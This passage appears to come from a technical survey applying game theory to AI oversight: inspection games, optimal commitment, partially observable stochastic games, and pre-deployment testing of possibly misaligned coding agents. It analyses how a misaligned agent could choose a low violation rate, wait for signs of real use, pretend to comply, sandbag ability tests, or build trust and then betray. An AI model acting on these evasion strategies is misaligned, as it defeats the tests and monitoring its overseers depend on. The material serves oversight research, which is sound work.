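A second calculation shows that the company can't guarantee a catch rate above 50%. If the agent puts the flaw in payments a third of the time and in login two-thirds of the time, the three policies catch it 50%, 50% and 40% of the time, so no mixture of them can exceed 50%. The agent's best mixture can be found by solving the dual, a companion program that every linear program has. In a zero-sum game, the highest catch rate the overseer can guarantee always equals the lowest rate the agent can hold the overseer to.

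### Optimal commitment when the payoffs differ

That program can safely leave out the agent's preferences only because the agent's gain is the company's loss. In the inspection games, by contrast, both sides prefer compliance to a caught violation, so an overseer who commits to a policy must work out how the agent would respond.

Conitzer and Sandholm published a method for this in 2006. It takes each possible response of the agent in turn and asks for the best policy that would make the agent choose that response. Let *u*(*i*, *r*) be the overseer's payoff when it uses policy *i* and the agent gives response *r*, and let *w*(*i*, *r*) be the agent's payoff. For each response *r*, the program is:

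maximise Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *u*(*i*, *r*), subject to

Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *w*(*i*, *r*) ≥ Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *w*(*i*, *k*) for every other response *k*

with the *x<sub>i</sub>* again forming a set of probabilities. The constraints keep only those policies under which *r* is the agent's best reply. The overseer solves one program per response and commits to the policy with the highest payoff.

In the earlier inspection game, the overseer loses 1 for each check and 100 for each missed violation, while the agent gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 9 from a caught one. The program for "comply" allows check rates of 10% or more, and the overseer's smallest expected loss is 0.1 per task. The program for "violate" allows rates of 10% or less, and the smallest expected loss is 90.1. The method therefore gives the same answer as before, which is to check just over 10% of tasks.

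If the agent has 50 possible responses, we need to solve only 50 linear programs. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, where neither side commits, is believed to be much harder. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the problem to a leader who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome. It gives efficient algorithms for some versions and proves that others are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of them quickly.

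### Uncertainty about the agent's type

Uncertainty about the agent's type can also make the problem NP-hard. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent is misaligned, expects to stay in service, and would lose 9 if caught. It thinks there is a 0.2% chance that the agent is misaligned, expects to be replaced soon, and would lose only 1. Otherwise the agent is aligned and always complies. The first misaligned type complies if the check rate is at least 10%, and the second only if it is at least 50%. The company has to choose one check rate for all three types, so it needs a program for every combination of responses.

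| Agent that expects to stay | Agent that expects replacement | Check rates with this result | Company's lowest loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | 50% or more | 0.50 |
| Complies | Violates | 10% to 50% | 0.28 |
| Violates | Complies | none | – |
| Violates | Violates | 10% or less | 2.08 |

The best policy is to check 10% of tasks, which deters the more likely type but not the rarer one. If the probability assigned to the rarer type rose above about 0.44%, checking half of all tasks would become the better policy.

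With a single check rate, the overseer can rank the types of agent from easiest to hardest to deter, and only has to decide how many to deter, starting with the easiest. This ranking no longer works when checking one part of the code takes time from checking another. Deterring an agent that wants to tamper with payments may then mean failing to deter one that wants to tamper with login, so the overseer must search through combinations of responses, one for each type. Ten types with five possible responses each give 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, combinations.

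DOBSS, a solver for these games, puts all the combinations into one program. For every type *t* and response *r*, it adds a variable *z*(*t*, *r*) that equals 1 if that type gives that response and 0 if not. Each type must give exactly one response. If *W*(*t*, *r*) is the type's expected payoff from the response under the overseer's policy, and *B*(*t*) is the highest payoff available to that type, the central constraint is

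0 ≤ *B*(*t*) − *W*(*t*, *r*) ≤ *M*(1 − *z*(*t*, *r*))

where *M* is a very large number. When *z* is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the response must be one of the type's best. When *z* is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect. The ten types now need 50 yes-or-no variables instead of millions of separate programs. The solver fixes some of these variables, calculates the best payoff still possible, and discards whole groups of combinations that cannot beat the best policy found so far. In the worst case this still takes exponential time, but it is often fast enough in practice.

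*Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, describes how police at Los Angeles International Airport have used DOBSS since 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The schedules account for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs.

The same method failed for the US Federal Air Marshals, who have to cover thousands of flights a day, because the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of flights and marshals. Even ten marshals and 100 flights allow about 17 trillion assignments, too many for a program with one variable per assignment. The marshals' scheduling system uses a faster algorithm instead. Security games can also be simplified because the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a defender covers it. Many assignments are therefore equivalent, and 100 coverage probabilities, one per flight,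 are enough to calculate both sides' payoffs. The defender must still find real schedules that produce those probabilities.

An overseer of AI could use this shortcut for a list of separate tasks, but it is less useful when one task changes what the agent can do in the next.

### Games of many steps

Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, adapted an existing solver to compute commitments in games with many steps. Most research on many-step games with hidden information assumes zero-sum payoffs, for which announcing a policy costs the overseer nothing. Its standard model is the partially observable stochastic game, which has five parts:

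- States are the possible situations, such as which parts of the code contain a flaw.
- Actions are what each side can do at each step, such as which part to read or where to put a flaw.
- Observations are what a player learns after each step, such as a reviewer's report.
- Transitions give the probability of each next state and observation, given the current state and both sides' actions.
- Rewards give the overseer's payoff at each step, and the agent receives the opposite.

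The model also needs a starting probability for each state and, if the game has no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

These games are extremely hard to solve when both sides lack information. The overseer's best action depends not only on its own belief about the state, but also on what the agent believes, what the agent believes about the overseer's belief, and so on. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) avoids these nested beliefs by assuming that one player, here the agent, sees everything except the action its opponent is about to take. The overseer then doesn't need to guess what the agent knows, and the agent can work out the overseer's belief because it has seen everything the overseer has seen.

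Assuming that the agent sees everything is a worst case, so a policy that does well under this assumption does at least as well against an agent that sees less. However, a one-sided model cannot be used to measure the benefit of secrecy. In the earlier game with two nights and one check, hiding past checks raised the company's value from −1/3 to 0, and a one-sided model always gives the lower value.

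### Why the value is convex in the overseer's belief

Suppose a misaligned agent has hidden a flaw in either the payments code or the login code. Each night the company reviews one of the two. If the flaw is there, the company finds it and the game ends. If not, the company loses 1, and the agent chooses where to hide the flaw the next night. The discount factor is 0.9.

Let *b* be the company's belief that the flaw is in payments. If *b* is one half, the company misses the flaw half the time, whichever part it reads. The agent then places the flaw at random, because an even belief is the worst one for the company. The value *V* of an even belief therefore satisfies

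*V* = ½(−1 + 0.9*V*), so *V* ≈ −0.91

At any other belief, the company first reads the part more likely to contain the flaw. It misses with probability *b* or 1 − *b*, whichever is smaller, and a miss means a loss of 1 + 0.9 × 0.91, or about 1.82. Its value is 0 if it is certain where the flaw is, −0.36 if it is 80% sure, and −0.91 if it considers both parts equally likely.

A graph of these values against *b* is V-shaped and convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The value is convex in every one-sided game because the guarantee from each complete plan for the overseer is a straight line in *b*. For example, the plan "read payments tonight and choose at random every night after that" guarantees 0 if the flaw starts in payments and −1.82 if it starts in login. The agent knows where the flaw is, so it picks its most damaging reply separately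 for each starting state. At a belief of *b*, the plan therefore guarantees the weighted average 0 × *b* − 1.82 × (1 − *b*), which is a straight line. The overseer can choose the best plan for its current belief, so its value at each belief is the highest of these lines, and the resulting graph is always convex.

Convexity means that free information never hurts the overseer on average. Suppose a tip will move the company from an even belief to 80% confidence in one part or the other. The tip raises the company's expected value from −0.91 to −0.36, so the company should pay at most about 0.55 for it.

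The company cannot update its belief from the reviewers' reports alone. If reviewers read payments and find nothing, the flaw was in login that night, but where it will be the next night depends on how the agent moves it. Solving the game gives a worst-case strategy for the agent, which the company can use to update its belief. Horák and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing actions during play. They prove that it achieves at least the value of the game, minus a small error, whatever the agent does.

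### Heuristic search value iteration

Most games have no simple formula for their value, though the flaw-moving game does. The exact method for a single decision-maker with hidden information builds the straight lines step by step. With two actions and two observations, one initial line can grow to 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion lines in five steps. Most of these lines describe beliefs that the overseer would never hold.

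Heuristic search value iteration concentrates on the beliefs that matter. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief and narrows the gap between them. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) extends the algorithm from single decision-makers to one-sided games.

The lower bound is made of straight lines, each giving a value that some plan guarantees. The upper bound is the lower convex hull of a set of points, which is valid because the true value is convex. In the flaw-moving game, the algorithm starts with a lower bound of −10, the value of the company's worst case of losing 1 every night forever, and an upper bound of 0, the best the company can do.

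It then solves a stage game, which is the game for one night with an estimate standing in for the rest of the future. Both sides choose their actions for the night, and the value is

*V*(*b*) = max min [expected reward tonight + γ × expected *V*(next belief)]

where the overseer maximises and the agent minimises. This is again a linear program. The algorithm solves it once with the lower bound as the future and once with the upper bound. At an even belief, the lower bound gives ½(−1 − 0.9 × 10) = −5, and the upper bound gives ½(−1 + 0) = −0.5. Both are closer to the truth than the starting numbers were.

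| Updates at the even belief | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −2.75 | −0.73 | 2.03 |
| 3 | −1.74 | −0.83 | 0.91 |
| 9 | −0.916 | −0.908 | 0.008 |

After each stage game, the algorithm chooses which belief to examine next. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) gives one version of the rule. The algorithm takes the agent's best strategy from the stage game with the lower bound. It then compares the beliefs that could result from each overseer action and observation, and moves to the one where the gap between the bounds is furthest above a set tolerance. In the flaw-moving game, play continues only if reviewers find nothing, and the agent's best strategy returns the company to an even belief. In larger games, this rule directs the computation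 to beliefs that a capable opponent could bring about and where the bounds are still far apart.

The tolerance grows with depth because discounting shrinks later errors. To get an error of at most ε at the start, the algorithm accepts an error of up to ε/γ<sup>*t*</sup> *t* steps ahead. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it accepts almost 0.03 ten nights ahead. When the gap at the next belief is within the tolerance, the algorithm goes back through the beliefs it visited and updates the bounds at each one. It then starts again from the initial belief, repeating until the gap there is at most ε. In the flaw-moving game, this takes nine updates for ε = 0.01.

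An overseer who runs out of computing time still has a usable policy, because every line in the lower bound is a guarantee. After three updates, the company has a policy that loses at most 1.74, and the upper bound shows that no policy could lose less than 0.83.

In their 2020 paper, Horák and colleagues solved one-sided games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions. Games of that size can model patrols and pursuit on small maps, but the number of states grows quickly when many things can go wrong independently. If an agent may have tampered with any of 20 parts of a codebase, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, combinations of sound and altered parts. The 2019 paper addressed this problem for an attacker who spreads through a computer network. It replaced the belief over all combinations with one probability for each machine, which would mean 20 numbers for the codebase instead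 of a million. In the experiments, the simplified game was solved orders of magnitude faster, with a loss of less than 1% in solution quality. The paper also proves that the simplified value is never higher than the true one, so any error is on the cautious side.

### When both sides lack information

An overseer who wants to benefit from secret checks must solve the general game, in which the agent also has to guess. Solving it backwards from the last step, as in the two-night game, can produce a policy that the agent can exploit. Suppose the agent hides a flaw in one of two changes on Monday, and the company picks one to read on Tuesday without knowing which contains the flaw. If the solver treats the agent as equally likely to have chosen either change, both choices on Tuesday look equally good, and the solver may settle on always reading the payments change. The agent would then put every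 flaw in the login change, as in the two-change game.

*HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by planning over the probability distribution of everything both players may have done and seen so far. Neither player knows this distribution during play, but a planner can calculate with it beforehand. The paper proves that the value obeys a step-by-step equation like the one above, and that its version of heuristic search finds, in finite time, a policy within ε of the best guarantee.

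The games used to test heuristic search had only two to four states and two to six steps, and an older method was faster on most of them. The older method writes the whole game as a single linear program with a variable for each sequence of a player's own moves. This is far more compact than listing complete plans, but the number of sequences still grows exponentially with the length of the game. A player with four actions and three observations has 20,736 possible histories after four steps and about 62 billion after ten. In a test game of that size, solving the linear program took 14 minutes for four steps and ran out of time at five. Heuristic search still had a large gap at both lengths after an hour.

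Progress since then has come mainly from reducing the computation each update needs. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) proves that any finite zero-sum game of this kind can be converted into one with no hidden information at the planning level, without changing its value or its equilibria. The converted game is then solved at a sample of the situations that could arise. The paper also proves a limit on the resulting policy's exploitability, which is how far an opponent who knows the policy could push the overseer's expected payoff below the value of the game. This limit shrinks in proportion to the largest distance between a possible situation and the nearest sampled one. However, the fastest variants of the method prune some of the stored information, and combining both kinds of pruning can lose the guarantee.

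*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) splits each update into two smaller steps. The planner chooses a rule for one player and then a rule for the other, although the players still move at the same time in the game. The computation needed for an update is then polynomial in the amount of information stored. On one test game with ten steps, the split cut computing time from 7,648 seconds to 287.

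*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) keeps one policy for each player and improves both in small steps, in the situations that arise when the two policies play each other, instead of trying to estimate the value everywhere. The method can handle games of 100 steps, but the proof that it converges to an equilibrium depends on exact updates, enough exploration and further technical conditions.

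Recycling Robot, a game with four states, gives a sense of the progress.

| Method | Steps | Computing time | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search (2022) | 3 | 4 minutes | gap below 1% of the payoff range |
| Sampled points (2025) | 7 | under 2 hours | exploitability 0.02, value about 0.5 |
| Split updates (2026) | 10 | 27 minutes | exploitability 0.00, value about 0.6 |
| Gradual improvement (2026) | 100 | 70 minutes | exploitability 0.68, value about 4.9 |

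The figures come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. The length of solvable games has grown more than thirtyfold in four years, but in the 100-step game, an informed opponent could still take away about 14% of the value. The number of states has hardly changed. To model a year of daily decisions about a coding agent, a company would need a longer game than any of these and, unless it simplified drastically, far more states.

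### The limits of a menu

A language model's strategies are also too numerous to list. A strategy specifies what the model would write in response to every possible input, and a model that chooses each word or word fragment from 100,000 possibilities can produce 10<sup>500</sup> different passages of 100 fragments. AI researchers have described the deployment of an untrusted model as a partially observable stochastic game, but a computed solution covers only the strategies that someone has included in the game.

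In the release example, suppose the company forgot that the agent could also hide a flaw in an outside software library that the code relies on. Focusing on payments or login catches such a flaw 10% of the time, and the sweep catches it 60% of the time. The policy that the company computed never uses the sweep, so it guarantees only 10% instead of 50%. If the company adds the library to the linear program, the best policy is to sweep two-thirds of the time and split the remaining third evenly between payments and login, which guarantees 43%.

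Omissions on the overseer's side are less dangerous. If the company had forgotten the sweep but remembered the library, it would have computed a guarantee of 10%, which is poor but still holds. Leaving out a policy can only make the computed value too low, whereas leaving out an agent strategy can only make it too high. Delage and colleagues use the same fact in their algorithm, where a finite set of stored replies for one player gives an optimistic bound for the other. An overseer with limited time to build a menu should therefore spend most of that time listing the agent's strategies.

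Errors in the catch rates are easier to handle than missing strategies. If every catch rate in the table is within five percentage points of the truth, the computed policy guarantees a catch rate no more than five points below its computed value. The company needs about 400 trials with planted flaws to estimate one rate that precisely, and roughly 3,500 for a table of three policies and three strategies. But no number of trials on the listed strategies would reveal that the library was missing from the table.

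The double oracle method extends a menu of strategies step by step. It solves the game on a small menu, then searches outside that menu for the agent's best reply to the overseer's computed policy and the overseer's best reply to the agent's computed strategy. It adds both replies to the menu and solves the game again. When neither search finds an improvement, the solution is optimal for the full game, even if the menu contains only a tiny fraction of all strategies. The release example would need one extra round, because the search for the agent's best reply would find the library immediately.

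This conclusion holds only if the search for the agent's best reply is exhaustive. A computer can search exhaustively in a game with four states, but for a language model the company would have to rely on testers or on another AI trained to look for weaknesses. If they find no better strategy, there may be none, or they may have missed it. The computed value is then an upper limit on what the policy guarantees, and the company does not know how much lower the true value is.

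## What can good behaviour reveal about an AI's aims?

In the inspection and security games, the overseer takes its credence as given and decides how much to check. The overseer can also try to improve that credence by running tests before relying on the agent. How much it learns depends on how a misaligned agent would behave in the tests.

In the coding-assistant model of Kovařík and colleagues, the company uses the agent for 10,000 real tasks only if 1,000 tests show no violation. Before testing, the company assigns a 50% probability to the agent being misaligned. If a misaligned agent violates at a fixed rate of 1%, a clean run lowers that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. The probability falls only to 27% if a misaligned agent chooses its own rate and cannot tell tests from real tasks.

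### The violation rate an agent would choose

A higher violation rate *p* means more violations in real use but a smaller chance of getting that far. The agent's expected payoff, (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> × 10,000*p*, is highest where its derivative is zero:

1 − *p* = 1,000*p*, so *p* = 1/1,001

An agent that violates at this rate passes 37% of the time and then commits about 10 violations. The best rate does not depend on the number of real tasks, so an agent that expected a million of them would violate at the same rate.

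With *n* tests, the best rate is 1/(*n* + 1):

| Tests | Agent's best violation rate | Chance of passing | Credence after a clean run | Violations in 10,000 tasks if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 39% | 28% | 909 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 37% | 27% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 27% | 1 |

After the first ten tests, the company learns almost nothing more about the agent's type, because a misaligned agent becomes more careful in proportion to the number of tests. Further tests still reduce the harm a misaligned agent does. The company can therefore learn a good deal about how the agent will behave without learning much about its aims.

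Evidence about an agent's type is only as strong as its likelihood ratio, which depends on both the company's choice of tests and the agent's choice of *p*.

### How much the agent values being used

These results assume that complying on a real task is worth exactly as much to the agent as rejection. Let *v* be the value of complying on a real task, where a violation is worth 1 and rejection is worth 0. The best rate is then

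*p* = 1 − [1/(1 − *v*)] × 1,000/1,001

or zero if this is negative. Very small changes in *v* make a large difference:

| Value of complying (*v*) | Best violation rate | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Credence after a clean run | Violations in 10,000 tasks if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1.09% | 0.002% | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 0.20% | 14% | 12% | 20 |
| 0 | 0.10% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
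| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 61% | 38% | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |

The rate reaches zero when *v* is 1/1,001. If an agent that never violates began violating at some tiny rate *e*, it would gain 10,000*e*(1 − *v*) in real use. It would also add a 1,000*e* chance of failing the tests and losing the 10,000*v* it would have gained from complying. The expected loss is larger than the gain once *v* exceeds 1/1,001.

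A negative *v* means that the agent would rather face rejection than do honest work, perhaps because the work serves aims it opposes or because it expects a successor with similar aims to replace it. Chen and colleagues note that expecting such a successor could make tests less effective at restraining an agent. An agent with this expectation also takes more risks, which makes it easier to catch.

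In the last row, the agent behaves exactly like an aligned agent as long as it cannot tell real tasks from tests. It does no harm in that case, but the company learns nothing about its type from a clean run.

The company does not know *v*, and testing changes which misaligned agents it is likely to face, because tests remove the reckless ones first and leave those most willing to wait. Suppose a misaligned agent is equally likely to have a *v* of −0.01, 0 or 0.001. After a clean run, the company's credence is 31%. If the agent is misaligned, there is now a 73% chance that it is the most patient kind, up from one in three.

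### Screening and disciplining

Chen and colleagues built the model that Kovařík and colleagues draw on. It separates screening, which removes misaligned agents before use, from disciplining, which makes those that pass behave better in use.

In their model, there are some tests and then one real task, if the overseer decides to use the agent. The overseer gains *G* if the agent complies on the real task and loses 1 if it violates. A misaligned agent gains *R* from a violation but loses 1 by complying, so it would rather face rejection than comply every time. If the overseer runs *n* tests and rejects the agent after any violation, the agent's best probability of complying on each task is

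[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × [*R*/(*R* + 1)]

With *R* = 9, the agent never complies more than 90% of the time, because if it complied more often, being used would be worth less to it than being rejected. Its chance of passing is about 13% with ten tests, 0.2% with 50 and 0.001% with 100. A clean run therefore becomes more convincing as the number of tests grows, unlike in the coding-assistant model with *v* = 0, where the agent has no such limit on how often it will comply.

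Whether the overseer should screen out misaligned agents or discipline them depends on the stakes. The overseer breaks even on an agent known to be misaligned when the agent complies with probability 1/(*G* + 1). If violations are minor, with *G* = 1, that is 50%. An agent that complies almost 90% of the time is then worth using, because it brings the overseer about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. The overseer can induce this level of compliance by running many tests and setting the pass mark just below 90% instead of at 100%. A misaligned agent's best reply is to score slightly above the pass mark, so it nearly always passes. If the overseer starts with 50% credence that the agent is misaligned, its expected payoff approaches 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it identified and rejected every misaligned agent.

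Suppose instead that a violation does 100 times as much harm as an honest task does good, which might be true of a security hole. The overseer then benefits only if the agent complies more than 99% of the time. This agent will comply at most 90% of the time, so the overseer can only screen.

The lower pass mark works only if the overseer commits to it in advance. With many tests, an aligned agent scores 100% and a misaligned one just under 90%, so the overseer can tell them apart, but it uses both. If it decided after seeing the results, it would also accept a misaligned agent that fell slightly short of the pass mark, since that agent would still be worth using. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to meet the pass mark. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, the overseer can never do better than by screening out every misaligned agent.

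### Why it matters what the agent remembers

An agent that could count its tasks and knew there were 1,000 tests would comply 1,000 times and then violate. Both models rule this out by assuming that the agent does not know how many tasks it has already done. This is a case of imperfect recall, which *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as a player forgetting information it once had. The assumption would be strange for a person, but an overseer can easily make it true of software by starting many identical copies of the agent from the same saved state and giving each copy one task. If the tasks look alike, every copy is in the same position and has to use the same probabilities.

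The overseer can create similar doubt in an agent with a memory by choosing the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the real task is equally likely to be in any of 100 positions. The agent from Chen and colleagues' model gains nothing by waiting, because no later position is more likely to be the real one, and by waiting it might comply on the real task. It therefore violates on its first task, and the overseer catches it 99% of the time.

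The drawback is that the overseer must follow the draw, even the one time in a hundred when it requires using the agent without any test. A misaligned agent is certain to violate in that case. An overseer who is too worried to use an untested agent would want to abandon the plan then.

Chen and colleagues show that this problem makes testing useless if the overseer cannot commit. On the last task that could be real, a misaligned agent knows that no test can follow, so it misbehaves. The overseer foresees this. A clean record up to that point does not make the overseer think misalignment is less likely, because a misaligned agent that was waiting for the last task would have a clean record too. The overseer will therefore use the agent only if it would have done so without any tests. An agent with imperfect recall never knows that it has reached the last task, so this reasoning does not apply.

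| | Overseer can commit | Overseer cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent forgets earlier tasks** | can screen or discipline | can screen |
| **Agent remembers earlier tasks** | can screen or discipline, by randomising the number of tests | gains nothing from tests |

The table applies to agents that would rather face rejection than comply. If the agent prefers to comply, as with a positive *v*, the overseer can bring it arbitrarily close to full compliance in all four cases.

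Chen and colleagues also list the conditions a task must meet for this to work. The overseer must be able to simulate the task convincingly, the agent must care only about the real version, and the overseer must be able to judge how well the agent did. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to judge. A project that takes months to show results is much harder to judge and also harder to simulate, but such projects may be among the most valuable uses of AI.

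### When the agent recognises some tests

AI systems can already distinguish tests from real use to some extent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading language models perform well above chance at this. The effects of partial recognition depend on whether the tests or the real tasks are recognisable.

If the coding assistant with *v* = 0 recognises 90% of tests but sees nothing distinctive in real tasks, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests can catch it, because it complies in every test it recognises. It therefore behaves as if the company had run only 100 tests, and violates on about 1% of the tasks it does not recognise as tests. It passes 37% of the time and commits about 100 violations in use instead of 10. Poor grading has the same effect. If reviewers notice only 60% of the violations in tests, the 1,000 tests are as effective as about 600 perfectly graded ones, and an agent that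 passes commits about 17 violations.

In both cases, a clean run still lowers the credence to 27%. The company would have to measure how realistic its tests are and how often its reviewers miss a violation, since it cannot infer either from the clean run.

Signs that a task is real do more damage, because the agent can wait for one before it violates. If 1% of real tasks carry a sign that never appears in a test, such an agent passes every test and commits about 100 violations. A result from Chen and colleagues implies that, with 1,000 tests, waiting is still the agent's best plan even if only one real task in 1,001 carries such a sign. The violations that the agent expects to commit safely play the same role as *v* in the earlier table, because it would lose them by failing a test.

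Adding tests can then make a clean run less informative. Suppose one real task in 2,000 carries a sign:

| | 1,000 tests | 2,000 tests | 4,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a misaligned agent passes | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Credence after a clean run | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Violations if it passes | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With 1,000 tests, the agent takes an occasional risk on tasks without a sign. With 2,000, the risk is no longer worthwhile, so the agent waits for a sign. Adding more tests after that reveals and prevents nothing.

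An overseer can tolerate more signs of real use if the agent dislikes complying. The agent with *R* = 9 does badly by waiting for signs that are too rare, because it loses on every real task without one. Enough tests will still catch it almost surely, provided that fewer than 10% of real tasks carry an unmistakable sign. Chen and colleagues prove that if the signs are merely suggestive, enough tests will catch such an agent however strong the hints are, as long as every hint also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. Anything the agent might take as proof of real use should therefore sometimes appear in a test, but not every test has to be perfectly realistic.

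The kinds of task in the tests also matter. Tewolde and colleagues extend the model to several kinds of task and several rounds of real use, and point out that an agent may behave well in one kind of task because it hopes to misbehave in another. Suppose a security hole in payment code is worth 100 times as much to the agent as one in an internal report. If the company tests it on both, the agent takes risks only in the payment code. A clean record on the reports then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no evidence about the agent's aims, even if the agent could not tell that any of the reports was a test.

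### When both types behave alike

If a misaligned agent recognises every test, it behaves in the tests exactly as an aligned agent would. Economists call this pooling, and it leaves the company's credence at 50%.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general principle that if two hypotheses about an agent's aims give the same probability to every possible set of test results, no rule based only on those results can tell them apart. Better statistics or more tests of the same kind would not help. The principle applies even if the agent isn't planning anything, because a model that had merely learned to behave well on inputs that look like tests would produce the same results as one that was hiding its aims.

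According to Santos-Grueiro, such tests can still expose particular failures and show how the agent behaves under the tested conditions. To learn about its aims, the overseer needs an observation that would differ between the types, and Santos-Grueiro suggests looking for it inside the model. Kovařík and colleagues caution that an advanced AI might know about such an examination and adapt to it as well, although they accept that deception may be harder there than in a standard test.

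Pooling can also occur when the agent recognises no tests, if it can do harm that the company cannot see. Kovařík and colleagues add an action called "pretend", which serves the agent's aims somewhat less well than an open violation but looks the same as complying. A misaligned agent would never choose to comply, because pretending is just as safe and worth more. According to the formula for *v*, if pretending is worth at least 1/1,001 of an open violation, the agent pretends every time and always passes. If it is worth 5%, the agent gains as much over 10,000 real tasks as it would from 500 open violations. The same tests would have limited an agent without this option to about 10 open violations.

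### Honest mistakes

An aligned agent may also write insecure code by accident, and a reviewer may be unable to tell the accident from a planted flaw. If aligned agents make such mistakes on 0.1% of tasks, a company that rejects any agent that fails even one of 1,000 tests will reject 63% of aligned agents.

Suppose a misaligned agent makes the same mistakes and also chooses how often to violate deliberately. The company could decide to allow one failure:

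| | No failures allowed | One failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents rejected | 63% | 26% |
| Misaligned agents rejected | 86% | 69% |
| Credence after a pass | 27% | 29% |
| Deliberate violations if a misaligned agent passes | 10 | 14 |

Allowing a failure makes passing only slightly weaker evidence of alignment, because both types of agent pass more often. The company keeps many more aligned agents, but it also lets through about twice as many misaligned ones, and each of those does more harm. Allowing a failure may be sensible for minor flaws but is harder to justify if one planted flaw could be disastrous.

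### Tests of ability

Overseers also test what an agent can do. An agent can deliberately do badly on these tests, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot show more ability than it has. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask when such tests can help an overseer deal with hidden aims. In their example, the overseer uses the test result to decide how much freedom to give the agent. The agent's bias, meaning how far its preferred action lies from the overseer's, may rise or fall with its ability.

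If more capable agents are less biased, the overseer wants to give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. Weaker, more biased agents cannot imitate them. The overseer therefore does as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias from the start.

If more capable agents are more biased, the overseer would like to restrict them more tightly, but any agent can escape the tighter limits by doing badly on the test. The overseer's best policy is therefore to set the same limit for every agent, which makes the test useless for this purpose. In a mixed case, where moderately capable agents are the most biased, the best policy sets a common limit and relaxes it only for agents that prove to be extremely capable. The same high score can therefore justify more freedom or no change, depending on what the overseer already believes about how ability and aims are related.

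When tests cannot distinguish aligned from misaligned AIs, the overseer can still limit what the AI can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this approach for an AI that advises doctors on which patients to treat, and describes it as complementary to testing. Suppose doctors know that 25% of patients need a treatment but not which ones, and treat nobody without further information. If they give the AI only one piece of information, which separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, a misaligned AI can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. It cannot mislead the doctors about the larger group, because a claim that most of those patients need treatment would contradict the known figure of 25%. An aligned AI can also help at most 1% of patients. The doctors can raise that limit only by letting the AI influence more patients, which also increases the possible harm.

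## When does a misaligned agent build trust, and when does it break it?

A test before deployment informs one decision, whether to use the agent. After deployment, the overseer repeatedly decides how much to entrust to the agent, and a misaligned agent repeatedly decides whether to keep behaving well. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this kind of relationship, in which one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party can establish its credibility only by consistently providing accurate information or useful service. An enemy has reason to do this too, because it can do little damage until someone trusts it. The theory explains why people maintain long arrangements without binding contracts, and when they benefit from exploiting the reputation they have built.

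### Cashing in

Suppose the software company plans to use its coding agent on two projects, one after the other. The stakes of a project, *s*, are what a misaligned agent would gain by betraying the company on it. The company notices any betrayal and stops using the agent. The discount factor δ is how much the agent values a gain on the second project relative to the same gain on the first.

If the agent betrays the company on the first project, it gets *s*<sub>1</sub> and nothing more. If it works honestly and betrays the company on the second, it gets δ*s*<sub>2</sub>. It therefore betrays at once only if

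*s*<sub>1</sub> > δ*s*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose δ = 0.9 and the first project has stakes of 10. The agent waits if the second project has stakes of 12, because waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, but betrays at once if the second project has stakes of 11, because waiting is then worth only 9.9.

The discount factor δ can reflect the chance of being replaced as well as impatience. If there is a 10% chance that the company will replace the agent between the projects for unrelated reasons, even a perfectly patient agent has a δ of 0.9. The overseer therefore has some influence over δ.

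Suppose the stakes in a longer relationship grow by a constant factor each period. If that factor is greater than 1/δ, each period of waiting makes betrayal more valuable to the agent, so it behaves well until the stakes stop rising. If the factor is smaller than 1/δ, the agent betrays at the first opportunity, when the company has the least to lose. The table shows how slowly a company must raise the stakes from 1 to 100 to make the agent betray early.

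| Discount factor | Growth per period must stay below | Periods needed to go from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
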